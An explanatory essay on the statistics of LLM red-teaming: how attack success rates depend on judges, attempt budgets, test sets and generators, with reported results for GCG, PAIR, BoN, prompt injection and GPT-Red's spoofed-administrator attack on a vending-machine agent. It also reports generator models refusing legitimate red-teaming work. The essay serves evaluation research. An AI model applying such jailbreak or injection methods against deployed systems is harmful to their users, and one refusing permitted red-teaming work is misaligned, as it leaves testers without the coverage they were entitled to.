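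Human labels are also imperfect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers agreed with their hired labellers on 95% of the replies they reviewed, so a judge that agreed with people 93% of the time on comparable material would have little room to improve. The paper tested four specialised safety classifiers, at least one of them built on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so it doesn't show that a recent general model with detailed instructions would also perform near chance. Erez and colleagues' test doesn't show that such a model would do well on the same replies, because garak's output includes many easy cases and a single author supplied the human labels. Someone would have to run such a model as a verifier on the flagged replies to find out.

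Even a mediocre judge can support a strong claim if the ASR it reports is far above its false-positive rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags at most 5% of failures on a given target and reports an ASR of 60%. Even if it catches every real success, the formula gives a true rate of (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 58%, and if it misses some, the true rate is higher, so the target is weak by the judge's criterion. If the same judge reports 3%, all of those successes could be false alarms. The 5% has to come from human labels on a sample of replies from the same run, because a figure from the judge's original validation may not hold for a new target or a new attack.

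## Does a higher success rate mean a weaker target or a better attack?

Even if the judge made no mistakes, an ASR of 65% for one attack and 40% for another would not show which attack is better. The researchers may have allowed one attack more attempts, tested it on easier requests or run the target with different settings. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but they still would not be comparable.

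### What a success rate estimates

An ASR is an estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of how a country will vote. Chouldechova and colleagues call the quantity behind it the attack success probability. Three choices define it:

- the success criterion, which settles what kind of reply counts;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the test set stands for;
- the attacker's conditions, such as access to the target, the target's settings and the number of attempts.

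On their account, a comparison of two ASRs is sound if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR estimates its own probability well. Judge error makes the estimates less accurate. A mismatch in any of the three choices can make the comparison unsound even when both estimates are perfect.

Much of the difficulty in interpreting a higher success rate comes from the number of attempts. One-shot success means a single attempt achieves the goal, while any-of-K success means at least one of K attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of any-of-K success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, making 392 attempts instead of one raises the chance of success from 1% to 98%, even though the target is no weaker.

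The names for these rates are also inconsistent. Some papers call any-of-K success "Top-1", but the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak method, uses the same term for the ASR of the single best prompt template across all goals. These two rates can be far apart. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR against Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests, once with each of its three sets of instructions. After three rounds, the best set had succeeded on 69% of the requests, and at least one set had succeeded on each of 88%, so a table could report either figure as "Top-1".

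### One attempt against 392

The figure of 392 attempts comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who compared their method, Generation Exploitation, with GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks each word. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

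Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how Huang's team had obtained each number. For Generation Exploitation, the team drew eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, the team optimised a string for 500 steps and then drew a single reply. The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single reply. If all requests were equally hard, a success probability of about 0.6% per reply would produce a rate of 0.89 over 392 attempts. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the intermediate strings from its optimisation.

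Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request from every setting to see how the settings themselves affected the results. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where replies are most random. GCG's rate was 0.31, so GCG might have come out ahead in a comparison at one attempt each, although the two figures come from separate experiments. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

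The any-of-49 rate on the 13B model rose with temperature even where the one-shot rate was flat. This can happen because the one-shot rate is an average, which doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-shot and any-of-49 rates are then both 0.2. Suppose that at a high temperature each attempt at any request has a 0.2 chance of success. The one-shot rate is still 0.2, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. The real data lay between these extremes. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had a success probability close to zero.

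An any-of-K rate, the share of requests on which at least one of K attempts succeeds, is a good measure of what a patient attacker can achieve. A target that fails one time in five on every request is more vulnerable to such an attacker than one that always fails on a fifth of requests and never on the rest. But a higher any-of-K rate doesn't show that any single attempt is more effective, and it isn't comparable to a one-shot rate.

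### Rankings that change with the budget

Giving every attack the same number of attempts removes the most obvious unfairness, but the ranking can then depend on the number chosen. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran eleven attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench and counted every call to the target. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to find a working prompt, succeeded on 60.5% of the requests within five calls, while BoN, which uses random typing noise, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

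The ranking also depends on the target, even with the budget fixed at 100 calls:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss (two sizes) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN | 96.0% | 92.0% and 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 58.0% and 22.5% | 85.0% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 41.0% and 30.5% | 78.5% |

Averaged over five targets, BoN beat six of the seven attacks that use a language model to write or revise prompts. But on GPT-4o, TAP and PAIR did much better than BoN's random noise, so their prompts evidently helped there. He et al. gave the LLM-driven attacks a generator with only seven billion parameters, and the attacks might have done better with a stronger one. An automated judge scored all the runs, and its errors could affect the attacks' scores differently.

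Researchers also have to choose how to measure the effort an attack takes. He and colleagues counted calls to the target because every attack of this kind has to make them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them or suspend accounts that send suspicious requests. But an attack called ReNeLLM achieved nearly 99% of goals on average with about four target calls each, partly because it may call its own generator many times before it contacts the target. That is efficient against a closely monitored service, but when someone attacks an open model on their own computer, calls to the target attract no attention and calls to the generator cost money too.

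Smaller changes in procedure can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in a science-fiction story with several layers. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one reply. When the team allowed each attack at most five replies per request, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of replies can't explain the whole reversal. The team ran the experiment only once and claims no statistical significance.

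Researchers can also gain an advantage by choosing the best of several versions of their own attack. Maple and colleagues combined PAIR's three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds, which gave nine versions. The best had a 69% success rate on Mistral-7B, but the average was 39.7%. For bijection learning, which teaches the target a code and sends the request in that code, the best of 36 versions reached 81% and the average was 16%. Researchers who tune their own attack but run a rival with default settings are comparing a maximum with something closer to an average.

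Maple and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of requests that at least one version of the attack instructions breaks, which was 88% for PAIR and 100% for bijection learning on Mistral-7B. These shares are higher than the best single version's, which they read as evidence that different versions break different requests. Part of the gap may come from the extra attempts, since three versions use about three times as many queries as one. Running the best version three times would probably have broken more requests as well, but they did not run that control.

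### Plain repetition as a baseline

An attack that gets K attempts should be compared with K attempts at the plain request, but many studies compare it with only one. Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts worked, but for the baseline they sent each plain request once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model that was among the safest they tested, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best jailbreak's was 0.88.

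Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. The any-of-50 rate was 0.83. In the original study, most jailbreaks other than the best one had scored below 0.6 on this model. The remaining 5-point gap between repeated sampling and the best jailbreak is hard to interpret because the two teams used different judges, but repetition may account for most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage.

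The 0.83 figure is probably too high as a measure of harmful answers. A temperature of 2.0 is far above usual settings and tends to produce incoherent text, which a judge may misread. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They sent each of 50 plain requests 100 times. A phrase list counted all 50 requests as successful, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions counted 50%. One of the researchers read replies and, without using a formal standard, estimated the figure at about 42%.

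The classifier that gave 80% comes from Huang and colleagues, who released it with Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same team's classifier to obtain their 0.83, so that figure may include many false successes. Repetition still had a large effect in Nguyen's test. The language-model judge counted none of the 50 goals as achieved with one reply per request, but half with repetition alone. A jailbreak that achieved 40% of these goals in 100 attempts would therefore have done no better than the plain requests. BoN's random noise, the control described earlier, is an even stricter baseline.

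### Requests that are not harmful

Most jailbreak studies count compliance as success. This is valid only if complying with any request in the test set would be a violation. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, such as adult content, requests sent without a jailbreak succeeded 80% to 94% of the time on some models. Either those models had almost no safeguards on these topics or the requests were acceptable. One request asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

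Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, which Llama 3 refused. Seven others were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do something forbidden, and answering yes isn't the same as doing it. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling voters, Llama 3 gave a template so generic that the researchers doubted it could persuade anyone.

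Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks achieved success rates over 80% in the political activities category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on such activities. The reviewers call that conclusion misleading, and their reading of the ten requests supports them, since only one clearly breaks the policy. A model that refused that request and answered the other nine would give a 90% attack success rate without a clear violation. Reasonable people could still classify some of the seven borderline requests differently.

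Success rates for different categories are also hard to compare, even when every request is harmful. If a target fails on 60% of the fraud requests and 30% of the hate-speech requests, the fraud requests may have been easier for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets were random samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then measure how often the deployed system fails on each topic, but most test sets are lists that researchers wrote.

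### How often the same attack works again

A one-shot result also describes an individual attack poorly. Freenor and colleagues define an attack's *discoverability* as its expected success rate over repeated, unchanged runs, and they ran each of 384 attacks 50 times to estimate it. The average of these estimates approaches the ordinary one-shot ASR, but it doesn't show how much the attacks vary in reliability. A generator with an ASR of 10% might have written ten attacks that always work and 90 that never do, or 100 attacks that each work one time in ten. A developer can easily reproduce the successful attacks in the first case. In the second, most attempts to reproduce a success will fail, but an attacker who keeps retrying any of the 100 will probably succeed.

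Freenor and colleagues then tested whether the extra information could improve a generator. They looked for pairs of attacks with similar wording but very different estimated success rates. They had GPT-4o work out what the better attack in each pair was doing and write ten candidate additions to the generator's instructions, then kept the one that gave the highest average success rate. As a control, they repeated the procedure with pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. Both procedures improved the generator, but the one that used repeated trials improved it more.

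That result makes sense, because single tries create false contrasts. Two attacks that each work 30% of the time will produce one success and one failure in 42% of single-try comparisons, and an optimiser would then try to explain a difference that is due to chance. But the evidence is limited. The paper shows the improvement in charts without printing the average rates, and GPT-4o served as generator, target, judge and optimiser. Repetition also took 19,200 attempts to find its pairs, while single tries of the same attacks took 384. Using the other 18,816 attempts to test new attacks might have helped the control too.

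Fifty repetitions also leave uncertainty about low success rates, which most of the attacks had. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing in all 50 runs. If it did, it would look harmless in the results, but someone who sent it 200 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### Small test sets and small differences in set-up

Even when two studies use the same success criterion, goals and budget, their ASRs can differ by chance because the usual test sets are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports that some studies cut their test sets to 100, 50 or even 40 requests, often without explaining how they chose them. Two studies that pick different subsets are also estimating success rates for different goals.

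The same team tested how much the technical set-up matters by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with 100 requests. They varied details that papers often don't report, such as the template that marks where the user's message begins, the model's numerical precision and the rule for filtering out tokens that no user could type. The any-of-K rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might have used. It fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. With only 100 requests, chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the drop to 47%.

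A whitespace token had an even clearer effect in another test. Llama 2 begins every reply with this token. The team's version of GCG achieved 91% of goals after 250 steps when it allowed for the token, and 63% when it didn't. If researchers made this mistake when testing a rival's method, the bug would give their own method a 28-point advantage.

A comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how these problems affect claims about targets. OpenAI researchers had reported that o1 was better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The Munich and Montreal team estimated the underlying counts from a published chart. Of 250 harmless requests, o1 answered 232 and Claude answered 222. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Of 313 harmful requests, the automated judge counted 274 correct refusals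 for o1 and 247 for Claude, a gap that would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. But human labels for the same test put the models at 92% and 90%, a gap that would occur by chance 38% of the time. The team still considers OpenAI's overall conclusion sound, but only because larger internal tests supported it.

The same paper also gives the case for small test sets. Strong attacks take a lot of compute. GCG's default settings require 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so a rule requiring thousands of requests would exclude many university groups. And a small set is enough when the effect is large. If one attack achieves 45 of 50 goals and another achieves 10 of the same 50 under the same conditions, sampling error can't explain the difference. Sampling error becomes a serious problem when a paper claims a lead of five points, as many do.

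### When one example is enough

Much red teaming doesn't need comparable success rates. A tester may only want to know whether a target can ever reveal a customer's data, and one confirmed case is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism. It doesn't matter here whether the tester made 10,000 attempts, tuned the attack to one target or used an unrepresentative set of requests. The tester still needs a defensible success criterion, because an example of harmless behaviour doesn't prove that the target is vulnerable.

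Testers also need a success rate to check a claim that a fix has worked. Suppose an attack succeeded one time in five before the fix. A tester who tries it once afterwards and sees a refusal has learned very little, because an unchanged target would also refuse 80% of the time. The tester would need 14 refusals in a row before the chance of an unchanged target producing them fell below 5%.

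## Does a generated attack reveal the target's weakness or the generator's habits?

An attack shows that the target has a weakness if the request was harmful, the judge was right that the attack succeeded, and it works again when repeated. Testers usually want to know more, such as which of two targets is weaker, what kind of request gets through, and what to fix first. Those answers depend partly on the generator, because testers see only the weaknesses that its attacks happened to test.

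### Two generators and two targets

In an invented example, two generators attack two targets with the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same judge. Their success rates over goals are:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 40% | 20% |
| Generator B | 20% | 40% |

A company that has only generator A would conclude that X is twice as vulnerable as Y, and a company that has only B would conclude the reverse. Both would have measured correctly. Testing more goals would make each company more confident in its conclusion but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

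A crossed design, in which every generator attacks every target, exposes the conflict. It lets a researcher split each success rate into four parts:

success rate = overall average + generator effect + target effect + pairing effect.

The generator effect is a generator's average over all targets minus the overall average, and the target effect is a target's average over all generators minus the overall average. The pairing effect is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the overall average and both of these effects. In the table, every row and column averages 30%, so neither generator is stronger overall and neither target is weaker. The pairing effects are +10 points for A on X and B on Y, and −10 points for the other two pairs. If B had instead scored 30% on X and 10% on Y, the pairing effects would all be zero, and either generator alone would have ranked the targets correctly.

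The size of the pairing effect is A's gap between the targets minus B's, or (40 − 20) − (20 − 40) = 40 points. With 100 independent goals in each cell, the standard error is about 9 points, so chance is a poor explanation. With ten goals in each cell, it would be about 28 points, and the table would be weak evidence of a pairing effect.

An average also understates the risk from an attacker who has both generators and can use whichever works. Against that attacker, each target would fail on at least 40% of the goals, and on as many as 60% if A and B succeed on different goals.

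Which target looked weaker depended on the attack when Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on the same three targets. One attack has a language model rewrite each request using five persuasion techniques. According to the team's language-model judge, it succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna and on 36% against Qwen3-8B. DeepInception, which uses a layered science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3-8B. The gap between the two targets shifted by 82 points from one attack to the other, which is far too much for chance. The reversal of the ranking is less certain, because DeepInception's gap is only nine requests. Averaged over all eight attacks, Vicuna was the weakest target under each of the team's three judges, and the team does not claim that this overall order reverses.

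A much larger crossed experiment, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), covers more than 600 pairs of generator and target. Average success rose with the generator's general ability, so the same targets look weaker when a more capable model attacks them. For each pair, the paper reports the highest success rate that any of the attack methods reached. These maximums are useful for studying the worst case, but they don't show whether the methods would have ranked the targets in the same order.

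Testing every generator against every target can't remove an error that affects all the pairings, such as a judge that misclassifies fiction. The averages also describe only the generators in the experiment. If those generators all tend to produce the same kind of attack, their results won't conflict, but the targets may still have other weaknesses.

### Repeating what works

A generator that learns from its successes tends to repeat them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this tendency. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, while Phi-4-mini was trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. The generator wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request and was rewarded only for success. Within each group of 16, training made the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeeded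 or all failed, the group provided no training signal.

Tava turned each attack into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares those distances with the untrained generator's:

ADR = (sum of average distances after training) / (sum of average distances before training).

After 24 updates, ADR was between 0.61 and 0.63 in each of three runs, a loss of 37% to 39%. Over the same updates, one-shot success against the original target rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Part of the loss occurred because the attacks grew longer, and long attacks score as more alike even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR was between 0.68 and 0.72.

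The style of the successful attacks changed too. An automatic labeller sorted them into seven styles. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to put the content into another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. Someone who read only the late attacks would conclude that hypothetical framing was the target's main weakness.

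The three runs gave different results on this, although they used the same models and settings and differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the training requests. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run. In another it made up 32%, and innocent-looking backstories made up 30%. The leading style therefore depends partly on chance, so a crossed design needs several training runs of each generator. The judge may also have contributed, since Tava had no human check of the judge's verdicts and notes that the judge's preferences could have favoured one style.

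The narrowing may also have come from the target, which was learning throughout and could have closed off the other routes, leaving the generator with only a few that worked. In that case the repetition would be information about the target. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by running the same training against a target that never changed. The generator still narrowed, and ADR fell to 0.52 after 24 iterations, compared with 0.55 when the target was learning. Training at half the learning rate left ADR at 0.71, but the attacks were less successful.

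The generator facing the fixed target also narrowed sooner, and Tava concludes that a learning target delays narrowing. This evidence is weaker because there was only one run with each kind of target, and the two generators had already diverged by iteration 2, before the first update to the target could have affected either of them.

In the last four iterations against the learning target, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. In the final stage of training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time. If 85% of the attacks used that opening, about 87% of the successful ones would have contained it. A developer who sorted the successful attacks by pattern would naturally blame the opening and block it, but attacks without it succeeded about half the time.

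A modest advantage can produce this kind of dominance. Suppose each round of training multiplied a pattern's odds by the ratio of the two success rates, 0.62 / 0.52, or about 1.19. A pattern that began in 10% of attacks would reach 85% after about 22 rounds. The actual training rule is more complicated, but it also rewards success and does not reward variety. The opening's ten-point advantage may reflect something about the target, but its share of the successes mostly reflects how the generator learned.

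Changing how a generator is trained can make its attacks more specific to the target. In *GPT-Red*, their paper on OpenAI's self-play generator, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training against a single target often produced a narrow class of attacks. They then trained an early version against nine fixed targets and replayed the attacks found on each target against the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which they take as evidence that the generator had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

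Testers can also learn from replaying attacks in this way. An attack that works on one target but repeatedly fails on the others suggests a weakness specific to that target, and one that works on all nine suggests a weakness they share. A single failed replay isn't enough to show that a weakness is specific to one target, because the failure may be due to chance.

Rewards for variety have had mixed results. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained generators on success alone, the generators' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's. But among the trained generators, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks, so the two goals don't necessarily conflict. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor generators. GFlowNets and quality-diversity search,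 described earlier, build variety into the objective instead.

When generated attacks lack variety, a finding based on them may also not hold for other models. Ozcam and colleagues trained generators against a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and then tried the attacks on the 12-billion-parameter version. The English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. The team attributes the drop to the Turkish attacks being more alike. The larger model may instead be safer in Turkish, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

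### Attacks that a generator won't write

A generator can't reveal a weakness if it refuses to write the attack. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (May 2026) describes this problem in a red-teaming agent built by the security firm Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and scores the results. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout, it ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours and reported an 85% success rate.

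Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that the agent's underlying model sometimes refused legitimate red-teaming work because it classified the operator's objective as harmful. Models with strong safety training declined work in sensitive categories such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He gave no count of these refusals, so their effect on coverage is unknown. Missed weaknesses in these categories could be among the most damaging.

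*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested refused to act as the attacker. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused outright, which broke the required output format and stopped the run. At other times it followed the format but wrote no real attack, so generator and target exchanged many messages without any jailbreak attempt. A scoring program that looks only at the target's replies would record such a conversation as a successful defence.

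Suppose a test has 100 goals. The generator refuses to attack 20 of them and succeeds on 40 of the other 80. If the tester counts refusals as failed attacks, the success rate is 40%. If the tester drops those goals, it is 50%. Neither figure shows how the target would respond to attacks on the 20 untried goals. A generator that attempted all 100 goals, with the same results on the other 80, could have scored anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reporting the refusals separately, by category, would at least show which kinds of goals went untested.

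Testers can get around refusals by choosing a more willing model, as Dreadnode did with Kimi 2.5, made by Moonshot AI. But they are then choosing a generator partly for its willingness, when its skill or the variety of its attacks might matter more. *ATTCK-R* ended up using only the Qwen-3 family. Tava, Ozcam's team and Padmakumar's team also trained Qwen models as their generators. If Qwen models share habits, these studies are less independent than they look, and agreement among them is weaker evidence.

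Training can also overcome refusals. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately started with a safety-trained model, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate on familiar kinds of goals from 34% to 85%. Such a generator may still refuse goals in some categories that its developers left out of training.

### One model in several roles

Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 both to generate the attacks and to judge the results. If Kimi misclassifies some harmless answers as harmful, it may write prompts that elicit those answers and then count them as successes. A separate judge could also be wrong, but it would be less likely to make the same mistake. A second judge, preferably human, should therefore score the same transcripts to check the 85% figure.

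Nguyen and colleagues disclose a similar overlap in their own experiments, where Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the replies. Their results offer a rough test of whether the overlap matters. Qwen3-30B counted 53% of those attacks as successful over the three targets, while a separate trained classifier counted 7%. On its own, that gap would suggest that the model favours its own work.

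The other attacks don't fit that explanation. DeepInception uses a fixed template that Qwen3-30B did not help write, yet Qwen3-30B rated 37% of its attacks as successful and the classifier rated none as successful. On PAIR, where Qwen3-30B had judged every round of the search, it gave a final success rate of 21%, well below the classifier's 46%. The two judges may apply different standards to different styles of reply. Human labels on the same replies would help settle whether they do.

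In the rewriting attack, the target model rewrites the request and checks for refusals. The language-model judge marked the attack as successful on 0% of requests for Llama 2, 64% for Vicuna and 4% for Qwen3-8B. Llama 2 may be hard to jailbreak, or it may have refused or failed to write a good attack on itself. The results can't separate these explanations because each model was tested only on attacks it wrote itself.

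A broader claim is that a model gives a biased picture of its own family's weaknesses. The bias could go in either direction. A generator that shares training data with the target may produce phrases the target is likely to accept, which would make it look weaker than other targets. Or the two may share a blind spot, so that the generator never tries an attack that an unrelated model would find.

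Padmakumar and colleagues come fairly close to testing this. They trained Qwen3-8B to attack Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B or Mixtral-8x22B. The version trained against Qwen3-8B averaged a 37.8% success rate on unfamiliar goals, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model and 29.4% for the version that scored best in validation. Training against its own model evidently didn't ruin the generator. But the team never used a generator from another family, so Qwen3-8B may simply have been a useful training target for any generator.

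They also compared two judges during training. Letting the target judge its own replies generally produced a better generator than using Qwen3-8B. Using one model as both target and judge can therefore work in training, although the other two targets are larger than Qwen3-8B and may just have been better judges.

GPT-Red also attacks models from its own family. It started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models. One of its attacks places text in a search result that imitates the target's step-by-step reasoning, including a made-up policy, and the target continues as if the reasoning were its own. Wallace and colleagues say the technique works against a wide range of models, so it isn't clear evidence of a family advantage, although a close relative might be especially good at this imitation.

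A direct test would use generators and targets from several families, with a judge from outside those families, and compare same-family pairs with mixed pairs after removing the generator and target effects. In the invented table, if A and X belonged to one family and B and Y to another, the same-family pairs would have a 20-point advantage. But with only two families, any other trait that A shares with X and B shares with Y could produce the same table. Own-family bias is plausible but largely untested, and the available results don't establish its direction.

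### Attacks that real attackers might not send

Wallace and colleagues provide the most informative comparison between a generator and human attackers. They took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had language models write new ones against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 could not test its attack on the target, its average success rate was about the same as the human rate. It did better when it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

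These results favour the generators, but the task was narrow. People had already built the scenarios, and the model only had to write the text for a given slot. The team cautions that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Even if people and models had the same average success rate, they could be exploiting quite different weaknesses.

Other comparisons are less direct. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform his agent at context-dependent social engineering, long-range reasoning and finding new exploit chains, but nobody had formally compared the two. In their comparison with human experts, Wei and colleagues limited both sides by the number of queries, which is fair for software, but people usually run short of time first. The team describes 12 of its 47 findings as new attack patterns.

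There is even less evidence about attacks from real incidents. None of these comparisons used a representative sample of what attackers send to deployed systems, so they can't show how closely generated attacks resemble real ones. Even the human-written competition entries were attempts to win under the competition's rules.

There is some evidence that training on generated attacks helps against human ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against it in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, once a person had corrected one grading error. This suggests that it learned more than GPT-Red's habits, which the 4% figure alone couldn't show. However, the human attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6, so the result doesn't show what people could find if they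 attacked the new model directly.

If an adversary could send an attack and the target would then do something harmful, the target has a weakness, however odd the text looks. The attack's style matters when estimating how often that weakness is likely to cause trouble. A tester who wants to estimate how often customers will receive harmful answers needs prompts that resemble what customers write. Testing whether a determined attacker can steal a file requires only an attack that such a person could deliver.

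Wallace and colleagues build this condition into GPT-Red's training. The generator may change one tool response, such as a web page or an email, or a small set of unprivileged files, but it can't rewrite the user's instructions. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules, so the generator earns no reward for attacks that depend on control a real attacker wouldn't have.

The search for an attack can still use information that an outsider lacks. During training, GPT-Red often has access to the target's full record of actions and the probabilities the target assigned to its words. A real attacker might need much longer to find the same text, or never find it, but sending it may require no special access once someone has found it. In one test, GPT-Red received a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and practised on a simulation. It then got the live system to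 cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, using made-up metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

Requiring attacks to look realistic can also hide weaknesses. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues reject any attack that doesn't resemble a plausible user conversation. This stops the generator from earning rewards for strange text and probably makes the results more relevant to ordinary chats. But the rule would also tend to exclude Best-of-N attacks, which use scrambled letters and random capitals that anyone can type.

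## If the generated attacks fail, is the target secure?

One confirmed success proves that a target can fail, but a run with no successes doesn't prove that it is secure, because the run tests only some of the attacks that anyone might send. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A run with no successes can still be useful evidence, depending on how many attempts it contained and how capable the attacker was.

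### What a run without successes can rule out

Suppose a generator makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures and no successes, a tester can say with 95% confidence that this generator's success rate is below about 1%.

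A 1% success rate may still be too high. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need about 6,000 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that this chance is at most 5%.

The bound is weaker when the attempts are related. If a tester makes 30 attempts at each of ten goals, the 300 failures are good evidence about those ten goals, but they cover only a sample of ten from all the goals an attacker might have. The target could still be weak on up to 26% of that full set. A generator such as PAIR revises each prompt based on the last one, so all the rounds of one search count as a single trial of that search. The tester also has to divide the bound by the judge's true positive rate. If the judge catches only 17% of real successes, as one small model did in Gao's test, 300 apparent failures would give a bound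 of about 6% instead of 1%.

Even when none of these problems arises, p describes only one generator in one set-up. Nasr's team tested GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attack template never succeeded. When the team had a language model search for better injections, it succeeded in 75% of about 80 scenarios. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and half of its successes took 58 or fewer, so the gap reflects repeated attempts as well as better attacks.

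These two results also show why a failed attack needs a positive control, a run against a target known to be weak. The template fails against GPT-5 Mini with or without a defence, so its failure is not evidence that the defence works. The search is more informative because its success rate fell from 75% to 47% when the team added Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust.

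*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports that an attack generator called AutoDojo did little better than the benchmark's original attacks against an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper leaves this result out of its stress tests because AutoDojo put too little pressure on the defence, and it notes that a different attack might do better. It could instead have counted AutoDojo as another attack that the defence survived.

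### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that most defences for language models are never tested against one before publication. Developers usually test their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general method such as GCG with little compute. For each of 12 published defences, most of whose developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work.

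All the attacks follow the same loop of proposing a text, scoring it, selecting the best candidates and updating the method. The team used four families:

- **Gradient-based search.** The team ran GCG against one defence and considers this family unreliable for language models.
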